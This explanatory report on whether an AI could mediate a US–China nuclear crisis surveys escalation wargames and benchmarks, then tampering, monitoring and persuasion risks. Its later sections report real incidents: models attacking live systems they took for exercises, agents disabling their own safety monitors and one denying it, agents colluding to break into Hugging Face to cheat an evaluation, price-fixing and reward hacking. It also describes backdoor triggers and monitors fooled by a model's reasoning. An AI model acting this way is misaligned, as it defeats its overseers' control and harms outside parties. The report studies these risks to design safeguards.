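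The second figure may overstate how often anyone fired a nuclear weapon. The rungs above 450 include "Strategic Nuclear Threat" at 850 and "Final Nuclear Warning" at 950, where a player threatens to destroy cities but launches nothing. GPT-5.2's highest choices in its two games of the standoff scenario were 850 and 950. A count by highest rung would record nuclear use in both games, even if GPT-5.2 had fired nothing. It is safest to conclude that nearly every game included nuclear threats from both sides, and that at most 20 included a nuclear strike.

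All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because simulated accidents raised its choices, 950 and 725 on the escalation ladder, to the top rung.

### What a game without people can show

Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, admire Payne's design but object to what others have concluded from it. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026), they argue that wargames are for studying human judgment under pressure, and that treating a game between LLMs as a wargame is a "category error" because it produces data about LLMs and very little about how people would handle a nuclear crisis.

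Panda and Reddie are also not surprised that the models escalate. The classic texts on nuclear strategy, which are presumably in the models' training data, are mostly about threats and resolve. Governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, and officials' private doubts seldom get into training data. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists write more about de-escalation and tolerating defeat, partly so that future models will learn from it.

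Two months earlier, Payne (2026) had proposed in *Shall we play a game?* that games between LLMs could be used to study crises, provided that researchers first establish where the models reason as people do. The paper also argues that deception and shifting attitudes to risk matter wherever the stakes are high, and more so as models begin to advise human strategists. Panda and Reddie's objection seriously challenges the first claim but does not undermine the second. The second claim is the one that matters for an AI mediator, because both governments would need to know how the LLM itself behaves.

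Payne suggests that training with human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate, but that a deadline could overcome this reluctance. The study's critics wrongly credit him with nearly the opposite hypothesis, that such training makes models prone to escalate. The early result for GPT-4-Base, which lacked that training and escalated most, fits Payne's hypothesis better.

League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a bitter border dispute. They argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows what causes AI models to escalate. The strategic literature, the feedback stage and the rules of the games are all plausible causes. Researchers could separate their effects by changing one at a time, for example by replaying Payne's tournament with a rule that both sides lose territory whenever either uses a nuclear weapon.

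### Thousands of multiple-choice answers

A tournament yields only a few dozen results, so CSIS and the technology company Scale AI have used questionnaires instead. Their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) put 400 foreign-policy scenarios to seven models, with different countries in the leading role, and collected 66,473 data points. The Chinese model Qwen2 picked the escalatory option almost 45 percent of the time, according to CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, and Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory. Models often recommended less force to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. If the US and Chinese governments consulted the same model in a crisis, it might therefore recommend more force to Washington than to Beijing.

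*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tests models on nuclear policy. Much of the same team wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt five times to each of eight models, four of them Chinese, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Every model recommended using nuclear force less than 2 percent of the time.

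The answers were unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, the figure was 42 percent. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. But a consistent model is not necessarily safe, since Gemini gave the steadiest answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

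The share of nuclear options depended more on which country the model advised than on how the prompt was worded. Averaged over the eight models, the share was 31 percent when the model advised North Korea and 10 percent when it advised the United States, with China just below the United Kingdom. Some of the variation between countries may reflect real doctrine, since models advising China sometimes cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share by at most eight percentage points.

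These results undercut an earlier warning about Chinese models. Before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, CSIS reported on a version of the nuclear study with seven models, in which DeepSeek recommended using nuclear weapons more than 10 percent of the time. It also said that DeepSeek and Qwen were more likely than other models to advise countries to acquire nuclear weapons. In the August paper, DeepSeek recommends using them less than 2 percent of the time, and no two models differ significantly in their advice on acquiring them. The later figures should replace the earlier ones. GLM is the most likely to recommend nuclear options and ERNIE the least likely, and both come from Chinese developers, so a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how its model will behave.

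Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (3 December 2026), which presented the benchmark to a wider public, stresses that AI should not make nuclear decisions. Jensen and colleagues agree, but note that LLMs may still shape the assessments and options that reach the people who make those decisions.

### How the set-up changes the answer

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) gave nine models a much harsher test. The model advises a country that has already armed its nuclear weapons and faces an opponent that has none. The model must choose the last move of a ten-round game. The country's leaders expect to win, a launch guarantees victory without retaliation, and the prompt mentions neither civilians nor morality.

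The language of the prompt greatly affected how often some models launched. When its side was winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of 30 runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the two sides were level, it launched in 93 percent of runs in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1, when comfortably ahead, launched in 53 percent of runs in English and 13 percent in Japanese.

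The language in which the model reasoned seems to matter more than the language of the question. When Touchent told Claude to write out all its analysis in English, that instruction alone raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 percent. When he kept the English prompt but asked for the analysis in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent. In Japanese, Claude often brought up the moral consequences and the deaths of millions, which the prompt did not mention. He suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, with its large vocabulary for the survivors and relics of the atomic bombings, makes the model more likely to consider the victims. This is plausible, but he could not inspect the training data.

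Five other models, including GPT-5.2 and the Chinese models Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2, launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent also tried French and Portuguese but not Chinese, so his results cannot show whether a model would advise Beijing differently in Mandarin, though they give a reason to check.

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 also appear in other studies, with very different results.

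| Study | The model's task | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power against another model | Reached rung 450 or higher in 9 of 14 games | Not tested |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a government | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Help a country win against an opponent that cannot retaliate | Launched in 93–100% of runs | Launched in 83–100% of runs |

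Touchent ran GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting, which may explain part of the gap, but the task and the rules probably explain most of it. A government choosing a model for crisis work would learn little from any one of these figures.

Users can also make a model less escalatory with simple changes to its settings or instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replayed the game from Rivera and colleagues' study with a small model, Mistral-7B. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. In separate runs with the temperature left at 1, telling the model to write private notes on de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated its occasional nuclear actions.

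Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security work are premature. Their evidence is thin for such a broad conclusion, since they tested one small model with ten runs for each setting. They also did not measure whether the countries still achieved their aims, and restraint can lead to defeat, as it did for GPT-5.2 in Payne's open-ended games. A lower temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, so it should reduce escalation only if that answer is already restrained. And if adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt can make a model escalate less, whoever controls the prompt can just as easily remove them.

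Better reasoning may not make a model more restrained. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment on 12 models, including OpenAI's o1, in which enhanced reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices. Models in that experiment also launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

Researchers have published few such tests of the newest models. One informal exception is *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), a blog post from November. In its scenario, an enemy is about to kill 1,000 civilians on the model's side, and the only way to stop it is a strike that will kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. Fitoussi then had Sonnet play each side of a US–China confrontation, changing only the country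 names. As the United States it struck China 10 times out of 12, and as China it never struck the United States. The larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern, and the smaller Haiku 5.5 showed it more weakly. GPT, Grok, Mistral and the Chinese model Kimi struck most of the time, whatever the victims' nationality.

The runs were few, but neither Washington nor Beijing could accept a mediator with a bias like Sonnet's. Correcting for it would also be difficult, because the direction of such biases varies between tests. Sonnet 5.5 was more likely to strike when playing the United States than when playing China, whereas the models in Jensen and colleagues' study recommended nuclear options to the United States less often than to any other country.

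### Existing tests of mediation

A model that launches missiles when told to win might still mediate well. A mediator can fail without recommending any force, for instance by leaking a secret or by reassuring a government that is about to be attacked. Even a model that always recommends restraint might push the more cautious side into a bad deal.

Multiple-choice tests also leave out most of what a mediator would say. Jensen and colleagues allowed only two answers in their arms control scenarios, to cooperate or not, and GLM and Gemini chose not to cooperate about 70 percent of the time. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample of these prompts, the eight models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. A mediator would look for such conditions, but the original format gave the models no way to state them.

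The best existing test of LLMs as mediators is *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026), from South Korea. One AI agent searched the web for real disputes in eight fields, including trade, healthcare, law and international affairs, and a second agent turned them into scenarios. Copies of DeepSeek-V3.2 played the parties. Yun and colleagues kept only the 40 scenarios that ended in deadlock in all three runs without a mediator. They then varied the parties' attitudes, emotions and cultures, and ran each version without a mediator and with each of eight LLMs as the mediator.

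They scored how far the parties agreed at the end, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. If *S*<sub>0</sub> is the score without the mediator and *S*<sub>1</sub> the score with it, the mediator's contribution is

(*S*<sub>1</sub> − *S*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *S*<sub>0</sub>).

For example, if the parties reach 0.4 alone and 0.6 with help, the mediator has closed a third of the remaining gap to 1. The best of the eight models, GPT-5.4-mini, closed roughly that share on average. In international disputes, the eight models averaged 22 percent.

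Qwen3-30B was among the quickest to step in when talks deteriorated, yet in commercial disputes it left the parties slightly further apart than they would have been without a mediator. Every mediator did much worse when the parties were self-interested, which is how Washington and Beijing would probably begin. Scores also dropped, though less sharply, the further the parties' assigned cultures were from American norms. *CC-Mediation* (2026), a separate test with 1,661 conversations between people of different cultures, found that LLMs correctly identified the moment of conflict less than a third of the time. They relied too much on where a remark came in the conversation.

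Yun and colleagues tested mostly small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones might do better. Their design has deeper limits as a test of mediation in a military crisis. The mediator sees only the open conversation, whereas in bargaining theory much of a mediator's value comes from what each side tells it in confidence. The researchers measure success only by whether the parties reach agreement, so a deal that one side will soon break scores as well as one that lasts. The parties are also LLMs, and they negotiate only in English.

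### A test for a crisis mediator

A better test could keep the matched comparison and add human players, private information and accidents. Two teams would play the invented Taiwan crisis, one as Washington in English and the other as Beijing in Mandarin. At least some players should be former officials and officers from the two countries. Each team would get a private brief with its red lines, the minimum terms it would accept and its own network records. In most games, the briefs would allow a deal that both teams could accept. In a few, no such deal would exist, so any agreement would mean the mediator had misled someone.

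The organisers would assign the games at random to one of four conditions:

- The control group has a direct text line and no mediator.
- In the second group, a simple program interrupts with fixed, neutral questions about as often as the AI would. If this works as well as the AI, the pauses are doing the work.
- The third group has an experienced human mediator.
- The fourth has an AI mediator that can take confidential reports and propose terms.

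On day 3 only the American team would learn that a steering failure caused its destroyer to hit the Chinese cutter. The organisers could then see whether the team admits this, whether it confides in the mediator, and whether Beijing believes what it is told. On day 5 the Chinese network would fail for one of three reasons, again chosen at random: an ordinary fault, a stray American agent that nobody in the game knows about, or an attack that the American team has ordered, according to its brief. Without real attacks, the organisers would reward a mediator for blaming every failure on an accident.

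| Outcome | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Escalation | The highest rung either team reaches, and whether war begins |
| Understanding | Each team's estimate, before and after mediation, of the chance that the failure was an attack |
| False reassurance | The share of real attacks that the mediator calls accidents |
| Confidentiality | How much of each team's secret brief the other team can guess afterwards, compared with the control group |
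| Even-handedness | Whether the mediator proposes mirror-image terms when the organisers swap the two briefs |
| Durability | Whether both teams keep the agreement on a later turn when breaking it would pay |

Games between people are slow, so researchers could first eliminate weak mediators by running thousands of games with LLM players. They should repeat each case several times, swap the country names, change the mediator's working language, and add or remove a deadline, because each check has exposed a problem in an earlier study. They should also have a party lie to the mediator, and hide instructions to the mediator inside a message.

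The human stage would need many players. If 30 percent of games end in war without a mediator and a good mediator halves that rate, researchers would need about 120 games with a mediator and 120 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With two teams of three in each game, that is more than 1,400 players. Lamparth and colleagues' 48 expert teams would make only 24 two-sided games. Split into two groups, those games could reliably reveal a difference in the average highest rung only if it exceeded one standard deviation, which would be a very large effect. A realistic plan might use mostly students, with a smaller set of experts to check whether both respond in the same way.

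Even then, the players would know that no city was at risk, and the AI might behave differently if it recognised that it was in an exercise. Matlin argues that wargames can expose an AI's failures but cannot establish that it is safe for serious use. Governments could fairly reject a mediator that leaked secrets or reassured the victim of a real attack. A mediator that passed would still need what Matlin calls an auditable safety case, which for Washington and Beijing would have to cover who trained the model and who could alter it after the test.

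## Finding an AI that both governments could trust

A model that passed every test could still fail as a mediator if Beijing thought it served American interests or Washington thought it served Chinese ones. Before confiding in it, each government would want to know who built it, whether anyone had tampered with it, what its real goals were and how much it influenced the officials who used it. Engineers have fairly good methods for detecting tampering but know much less about how to establish a model's goals.

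### Five possible origins

The two governments could pick an American model, a Chinese one or a compromise, such as an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights so that anyone can download and run it.

| Source of the mediator | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An American model | Washington could examine how its developer trained it | Beijing would assume that American agencies had access to it |
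| A Chinese model | Beijing could examine how its developer trained it | Washington would assume that Chinese agencies had access to it |
| One model from each country, which must agree | Neither government depends on its rival's model | The two may deadlock, share errors or collude |
| An open-weight model | Both governments can test identical copies | Attackers can study it too |
| A model run by a third state or an international body | Neither rival controls the machines | The host has its own interests and may lack a model of its own |

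Washington would worry about a Chinese model's answers on Taiwan. China's 2023 rules forbid public AI services from generating content that undermines national unity, and a model built to obey them can't easily treat Taiwan's status as an open question. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The center itself decided which narratives were misleading, so Beijing would probably dismiss the finding.

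American models learn largely from English text, much of which treats Taiwan as a separate country, so Beijing would have the opposite complaint. In the invented crisis, a mediator would have trouble even naming the Chinese coast guard's inspections. Calling them a "blockade" would accuse China of an act of war, and calling them "customs enforcement" would accept China's claim to Taiwan.

On wider questions of foreign policy, a model's bias doesn't necessarily favour the country that built it. Some models that CSIS tested gave bolder advice to Washington than to Beijing. It isn't obvious which side this helps, because a government that follows bolder advice may win concessions or start a war. Neither government could therefore be sure which correction to ask for.

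The language of a prompt can also bias a model towards or away from escalation. Japanese prompts made several models in Touchent's experiment less likely to launch a nuclear strike, but French and Portuguese prompts made some more likely to. When its side was comfortably ahead, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in every run in French and Portuguese, but in only about half of the runs in English. When the two sides were level, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English but did so in 30 percent of runs in Portuguese. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, and none is for Chinese, but a mediator that spoke English to Washington and Mandarin to Beijing might treat the two governments differently.

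The mediator's designers could make it reason in one language and translate only the result. Touchent's figures suggest this would work. With Japanese prompts, Claude Sonnet launched in 80 percent of runs when he told it to reason in English and 7 percent when he told it to reason in Japanese. But the two governments would then have to agree on the language.

If the mediator consisted of one model from each country and passed on only the proposals that both accepted, neither government would have to trust its rival's model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model approves 10 percent of dangerous proposals. If their errors are independent, the pair will pass on only 1 percent. But the two are trained on much of the same public text, and their developers use similar methods, so the models probably make some of the same mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the pair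 will pass on 5.5 percent. The pair would also reject more sound proposals than either model alone. If each model rejects 20 percent of them, independently, the pair will reject 36 percent.

A more basic weakness of a pair of national models is that they could not safely hold both sides' secrets. If an American model reads China's network records, Beijing has to assume that Washington will read them too. The pair could still check translations and judge draft terms, but to share secrets with a mediator, the governments would need a single system that neither controls.

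An open-weight model could run on such a system, and both governments could study it beforehand for as long as they liked. Many of the strongest ones, including the DeepSeek and Qwen families, are Chinese, so American officials would ask what the developers had trained into them. Because the weights are public, an intelligence service could also run millions of private trials on its own copy to find wording that sways the model, then get that wording into the real talks. The two governments might reduce both problems by retraining the model together and keeping the new weights secret, though each would then wonder what the other's engineers had added to it.

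A third country could provide the building, the machines and the staff, but probably not the model, because American and Chinese companies make most of the best ones. Few countries are indifferent to the outcome, because many rely on the United States for defence or on China for trade. For a system that holds confidential records, the least bad choice still seems to be an open-weight model that both governments have examined, running in a third country on machines that inspectors from both can watch. A system that only translates messages doesn't need these safeguards.

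### Detecting tampering

During a crisis, the two governments need to know that the model running is the one they approved. They could check this with a hash, a short code computed from the model's file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and with a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Inspectors from each side could compute the hash with their own software and compare it with the one they recorded when they approved the model. The hash should also cover the model's instructions and the surrounding program, since changing either can change how the model behaves.

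A matching hash proves that the file is the approved one, but not that the machine is using it. A secure chip can help by hashing the software as it loads and signing the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. An inspector can then check the signature remotely. Both governments must trust the manufacturer, however, and American companies design many of these chips, which would bother Beijing. Researchers with physical access to the machines have also extracted keys from several designs.

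A clumsier method would be to run the model on both American and Chinese hardware and release an answer only if the two outputs match exactly. An attacker would then have to corrupt both machines in the same way to alter a released answer. But different chips round numbers slightly differently, and one tiny difference can change a word and then everything after it. Engineers would have to ensure that both machines use the same precision, order of arithmetic and random choices, which would slow the system down.

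Forged inputs are harder to rule out, because an office can put a valid signature on records it has edited. To discourage this, the governments could agree in peacetime that certain networks would send the mediator a hash of their records every hour. The hashes would reveal nothing useful about the contents, but if a government rewrote Monday's records on Wednesday, the records would no longer match the hashes sent on Monday. A government could still record false data from the start, or withhold the records from the hour that mattered, although the mediator would notice the gap.

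These methods depend on cryptography, which AI has recently made less certain. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. It did not name the affected systems (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). The mediator's designers could require every message to be signed with two unrelated methods, so that a forger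 would have to break both. They would also need a quick way to replace a broken method, and both governments would have to accept the replacement, possibly during a crisis.

An expert can learn little about how a model will behave by inspecting its weights. A large model has many billions of them, and nobody can work out its behaviour from these numbers as an engineer might work out a circuit's behaviour from its diagram. A team at Google DeepMind had hoped to reverse-engineer models in this way, but by December 2025 it had given up that ambition in favour of narrower practical problems, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, 2025) explains.

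Tests on a copy can miss a fault that someone has planted. Suppose a developer has secretly trained the model to favour China whenever a message contains a particular sequence of six words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>24</sup> such sequences, and an inspector who tried a billion a second would need more than 30 million years to try them all. Inspectors might still find the hidden aim without finding the trigger. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. The agents did better with a tool that turns a model's internal activity into words, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. A hostile government would presumably hide its work more carefully than these researchers did.

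Even a complete inspection would leave the governments unsure what the model would do, because its behaviour depends on its input, and nobody can know in advance exactly what that would be in a crisis. As a modest start, CSIS proposes that both governments test any AI that supports nuclear, military or crisis decisions for national bias, invented facts and resistance to manipulation, among other things, without sharing weights or classified data. They could probably agree on this sooner than on a shared AI, but unless they ran the tests together, each would have to rely on the other's report of its results.

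### Mistaking a crisis for an exercise

A model can also behave badly when nobody has tampered with it and its developers meant well. In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The models were taking part in security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

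Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, because they tended to dismiss or misread evidence that their surroundings were real. It also concluded that they were reckless, because they kept pursuing the task when this could do harm. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept writing that everything was simulated. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote.

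Claude Mythos 5 worried the company most. Researchers re-ran the model from points within the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the setting was real did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. But when researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the evidence without the preceding context, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

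Some findings are reassuring. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempt at concealment. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic also thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks the model to attack anything. But its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

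None of these models was mediating, so we can only infer that a mediator might treat a real US–China crisis as another exercise. This is plausible because developers would have trained and tested the mediator on thousands of invented crises, and a real one would look much like them. If it had seen 9,999 exercises for every real crisis, it would have good reason to start out 99.99 percent sure that it was in an exercise. Evidence 100 times more likely in a real crisis than in an exercise would lower that only to 99 percent. Even a model that reasoned perfectly could therefore make this mistake, and biased reasoning would make the mistake harder to correct.

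A mediator that thought no real government could be harmed might make a bold proposal just to see what happened, or reveal what one side had told it in confidence. Models sometimes behave differently when a decision looks like a game. Touchent presented his nuclear scenario as a move in a board game because several models had refused to answer when he asked directly about a strike.

Telling the mediator that a crisis is real would not help much. It couldn't rely on the statement if its operators also said so in exercises, but if they never did, they couldn't test how it behaves when it is sure a crisis is real. A hacker could also tell it that a real crisis was a drill. It would be safer to train it to act the same way in drills and real crises, and to show the raw evidence to a separate copy that cannot read the mediator's reasoning. The experiments with Mythos 5 suggest that such a copy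 would be more likely to recognise a real emergency.

### Watching the mediator

Both governments would want a monitor: software that watches the mediator and raises an alarm. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened this kind of software. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One suppressed alerts to the security team because of an earlier instruction not to send messages during a search. The other removed its monitor and then denied it.

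The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with the monitoring switched off. The company thinks the agents may simply have been too persistent in pursuing their tasks, but says it has no "satisfying explanation".

Applying this to diplomacy takes a further inference, but if a Chinese official told the mediator that nobody else may see a document, the mediator might stop the log that its monitor reads. To prevent this, the monitor should run on a separate machine that the mediator has no permission to change, and both governments should receive a notice whenever the monitor stops reporting.

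A monitor can also be wrong. Many monitors read a model's written reasoning, which can mislead them. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the surroundings were simulated. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen did catch such behaviour reliably. Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

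Researchers can try to read a model's internal activity directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who also work mostly at Anthropic, train one copy of a model to describe that activity in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain a good deal of information about the activity. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6, this tool revealed cases in which the model recognised a test without saying so, and the researchers confirmed them by other methods. A mediator's operators would badly want to know about such a hidden belief. But the training rewards descriptions for letting the second copy rebuild the activity, not directly for being true.

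Anthropic now bases some of its working monitors on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey's team says in the December 2026 update that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

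Two nuclear powers should not rely on a monitor alone if its own developers will not. Beijing would have to trust an American monitor as well as the mediator. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have made that trust somewhat easier to establish by publishing their training code and ready-made tools for popular open models. Chinese engineers could therefore build their own monitor and compare the results.

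### The power to persuade

AI systems have become very good at changing people's minds. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

A mediator could put this skill to good use, for example by convincing American officials that China's silence was not a sign of hostility, or Chinese officials that a withdrawing aircraft carrier was not preparing to attack. It may also need to persuade leaders that they can survive a compromise that looks humiliating.

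The same skill could make a false explanation just as convincing. If the carrier were preparing to attack, a persuasive mediator that had misjudged the evidence could talk Beijing out of defending itself. The mediator would also know what each leader privately feared and which concessions each had already considered. If it argued better in English than in Mandarin, one government might give up more than the other without knowing why. A leader who had changed position couldn't easily tell whether the mediator's argument was sound.

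If developers reward the mediator for signed agreements, it may learn to get signatures by misleading people. AI agents often earn rewards without doing what their developers wanted, which Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes as a growing problem. Kydd's argument about peacemakers implies that a government would also have good reason to ignore a mediator it knew would do anything to get a deal.

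National leaders have staffs, settled positions and far more to lose than the people canvassers ask for small donations, so nobody knows how much of the AI's advantage would carry over to them. The governments could require the mediator to address whole teams in writing instead of talking privately with a president. Each team could appoint someone to argue against every proposal, and wait several hours before accepting one. These rules would make the mediator less dangerous, but also less able to change a leader's mind when that was needed.

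### Could two national AIs collude?

If each country supplied a model, the two models might make a bargain that served neither government, as the AIs do in *AI 2027*. Such a bargain would require a common interest, a way to communicate unnoticed and some reason for each model to expect the other to keep it.

The nearest real evidence is from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI agents together broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goodfire describes the break-in as reconnaissance for cheating on an evaluation. In an August investigation, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents can evidently organise themselves even when their developers think they have no way to. But these agents came from one company and faced the same evaluation,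 so they had a common interest from the beginning, which an American and a Chinese model might not have.

Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four incidents, but each involved only one agent. A more relevant example from the same assessment is a simulated business in which Claude Fable 5 found reasons to engage in price-fixing, a practice it had previously called unethical. Price-fixing is an agreement between rivals at other people's expense, which is roughly what governments would fear from two national AIs, though a commercial game is very different from a military crisis. There is no public evidence that an American and a Chinese model have ever conspired against both governments.

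Officials could let the two models exchange only proposals, though the wording of a proposal could still carry a hidden signal. A human or a simple program could paraphrase each proposal to destroy the signal, but this could also ruin a deliberately ambiguous phrase. It would probably be safer for the models to fill in fixed forms for ships, dates and places, and for people to handle the delicate wording.

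### Compared with a human mediator

Supporters of AI mediation can fairly reply that human mediators are also fallible and sometimes biased, as Alexander Haig was over the Falklands. Envoys get tired, leak secrets and want credit for a deal. Rejecting an AI merely because it is imperfect would be unreasonable when the alternative may be a worse human mediator or none at all. The two governments could also test an AI in ways they could not test an envoy, for example by running it through the same crisis a thousand times with the country names swapped.

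But governments know how to judge human envoys. They can find out a diplomat's nationality, career and friends, and can usually guess which side the diplomat favors. A model's bias is harder to judge because it can change with the model's version or the language it reasons in. An enemy may be able to bribe an envoy, but it cannot replace one overnight with an altered copy that looks the same, as it might with a model. A human mediator in a war crisis would also have little doubt that the danger was real, while a model might be unsure.

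The reply is most convincing for narrow technical work, such as comparing two sets of network records and estimating the chance that a fault caused the failure. People are slow at this work, and experts from both countries could check the AI's answer. The reply is least convincing for private conversations with leaders, where an AI may be more persuasive than any diplomat and officials would have the least chance of noticing a problem with it. With the monitors available in late 2026, it would be safer for a human mediator to talk to the leaders and for the AI to check the records.

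## Informing leaders without hurrying them into war

Leaders would hear what was happening from their own staffs before they spoke to any mediator, human or AI. In the invented crisis, AI systems in both capitals would have sorted the radar tracks and intercepted messages about the collision within minutes, long before anyone offered to mediate. If an AI adviser has convinced a president that the other side attacked on purpose, a mediator may arrive too late.

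### A chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that the military quickly made plans to respond. Schuler (2026), summarising CNN's story in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft had taken off when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation.

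The mistake came from an AI chatbot. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked it about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the format apparently made the claim look like ordinary intelligence work.

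CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was really carrying. One source said the episode "almost started a war". Biddle (2026) goes further in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, writing that it could have led to human extinction, which is an exaggeration. In 1993, with no chatbot involved, American intelligence wrongly reported that the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed the ship for weeks, and inspectors found no such ingredients. China was furious but did not fight. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, and China's navy is much stronger now, but the most likely result was still a bad diplomatic crisis.

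### From sensors to a decision

Information usually reaches a leader in stages. Sensors such as satellites and radar collect data, analysts work out what it means, planners draw up options, and the leader chooses one. The chatbot's error entered at the analysis stage and carried through to an operation in progress.

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, is the best-documented military AI system and performs many of the middle steps in this chain. According to Defense One (2026), Maven suggests targets by comparing public data with classified databases, matches weapons to them and assesses the damage afterwards. The Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says more than 179 data feeds now flow into the system (GZERO Media, 2026). It could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added LLMs, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards.

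The United States used AI more in the Iran war than in any earlier conflict. Lyngaas reports for CNN, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that tools such as Claude searched data and flagged possible targets for commanders. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that in the first 24 hours Maven produced hundreds of strike coordinates and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

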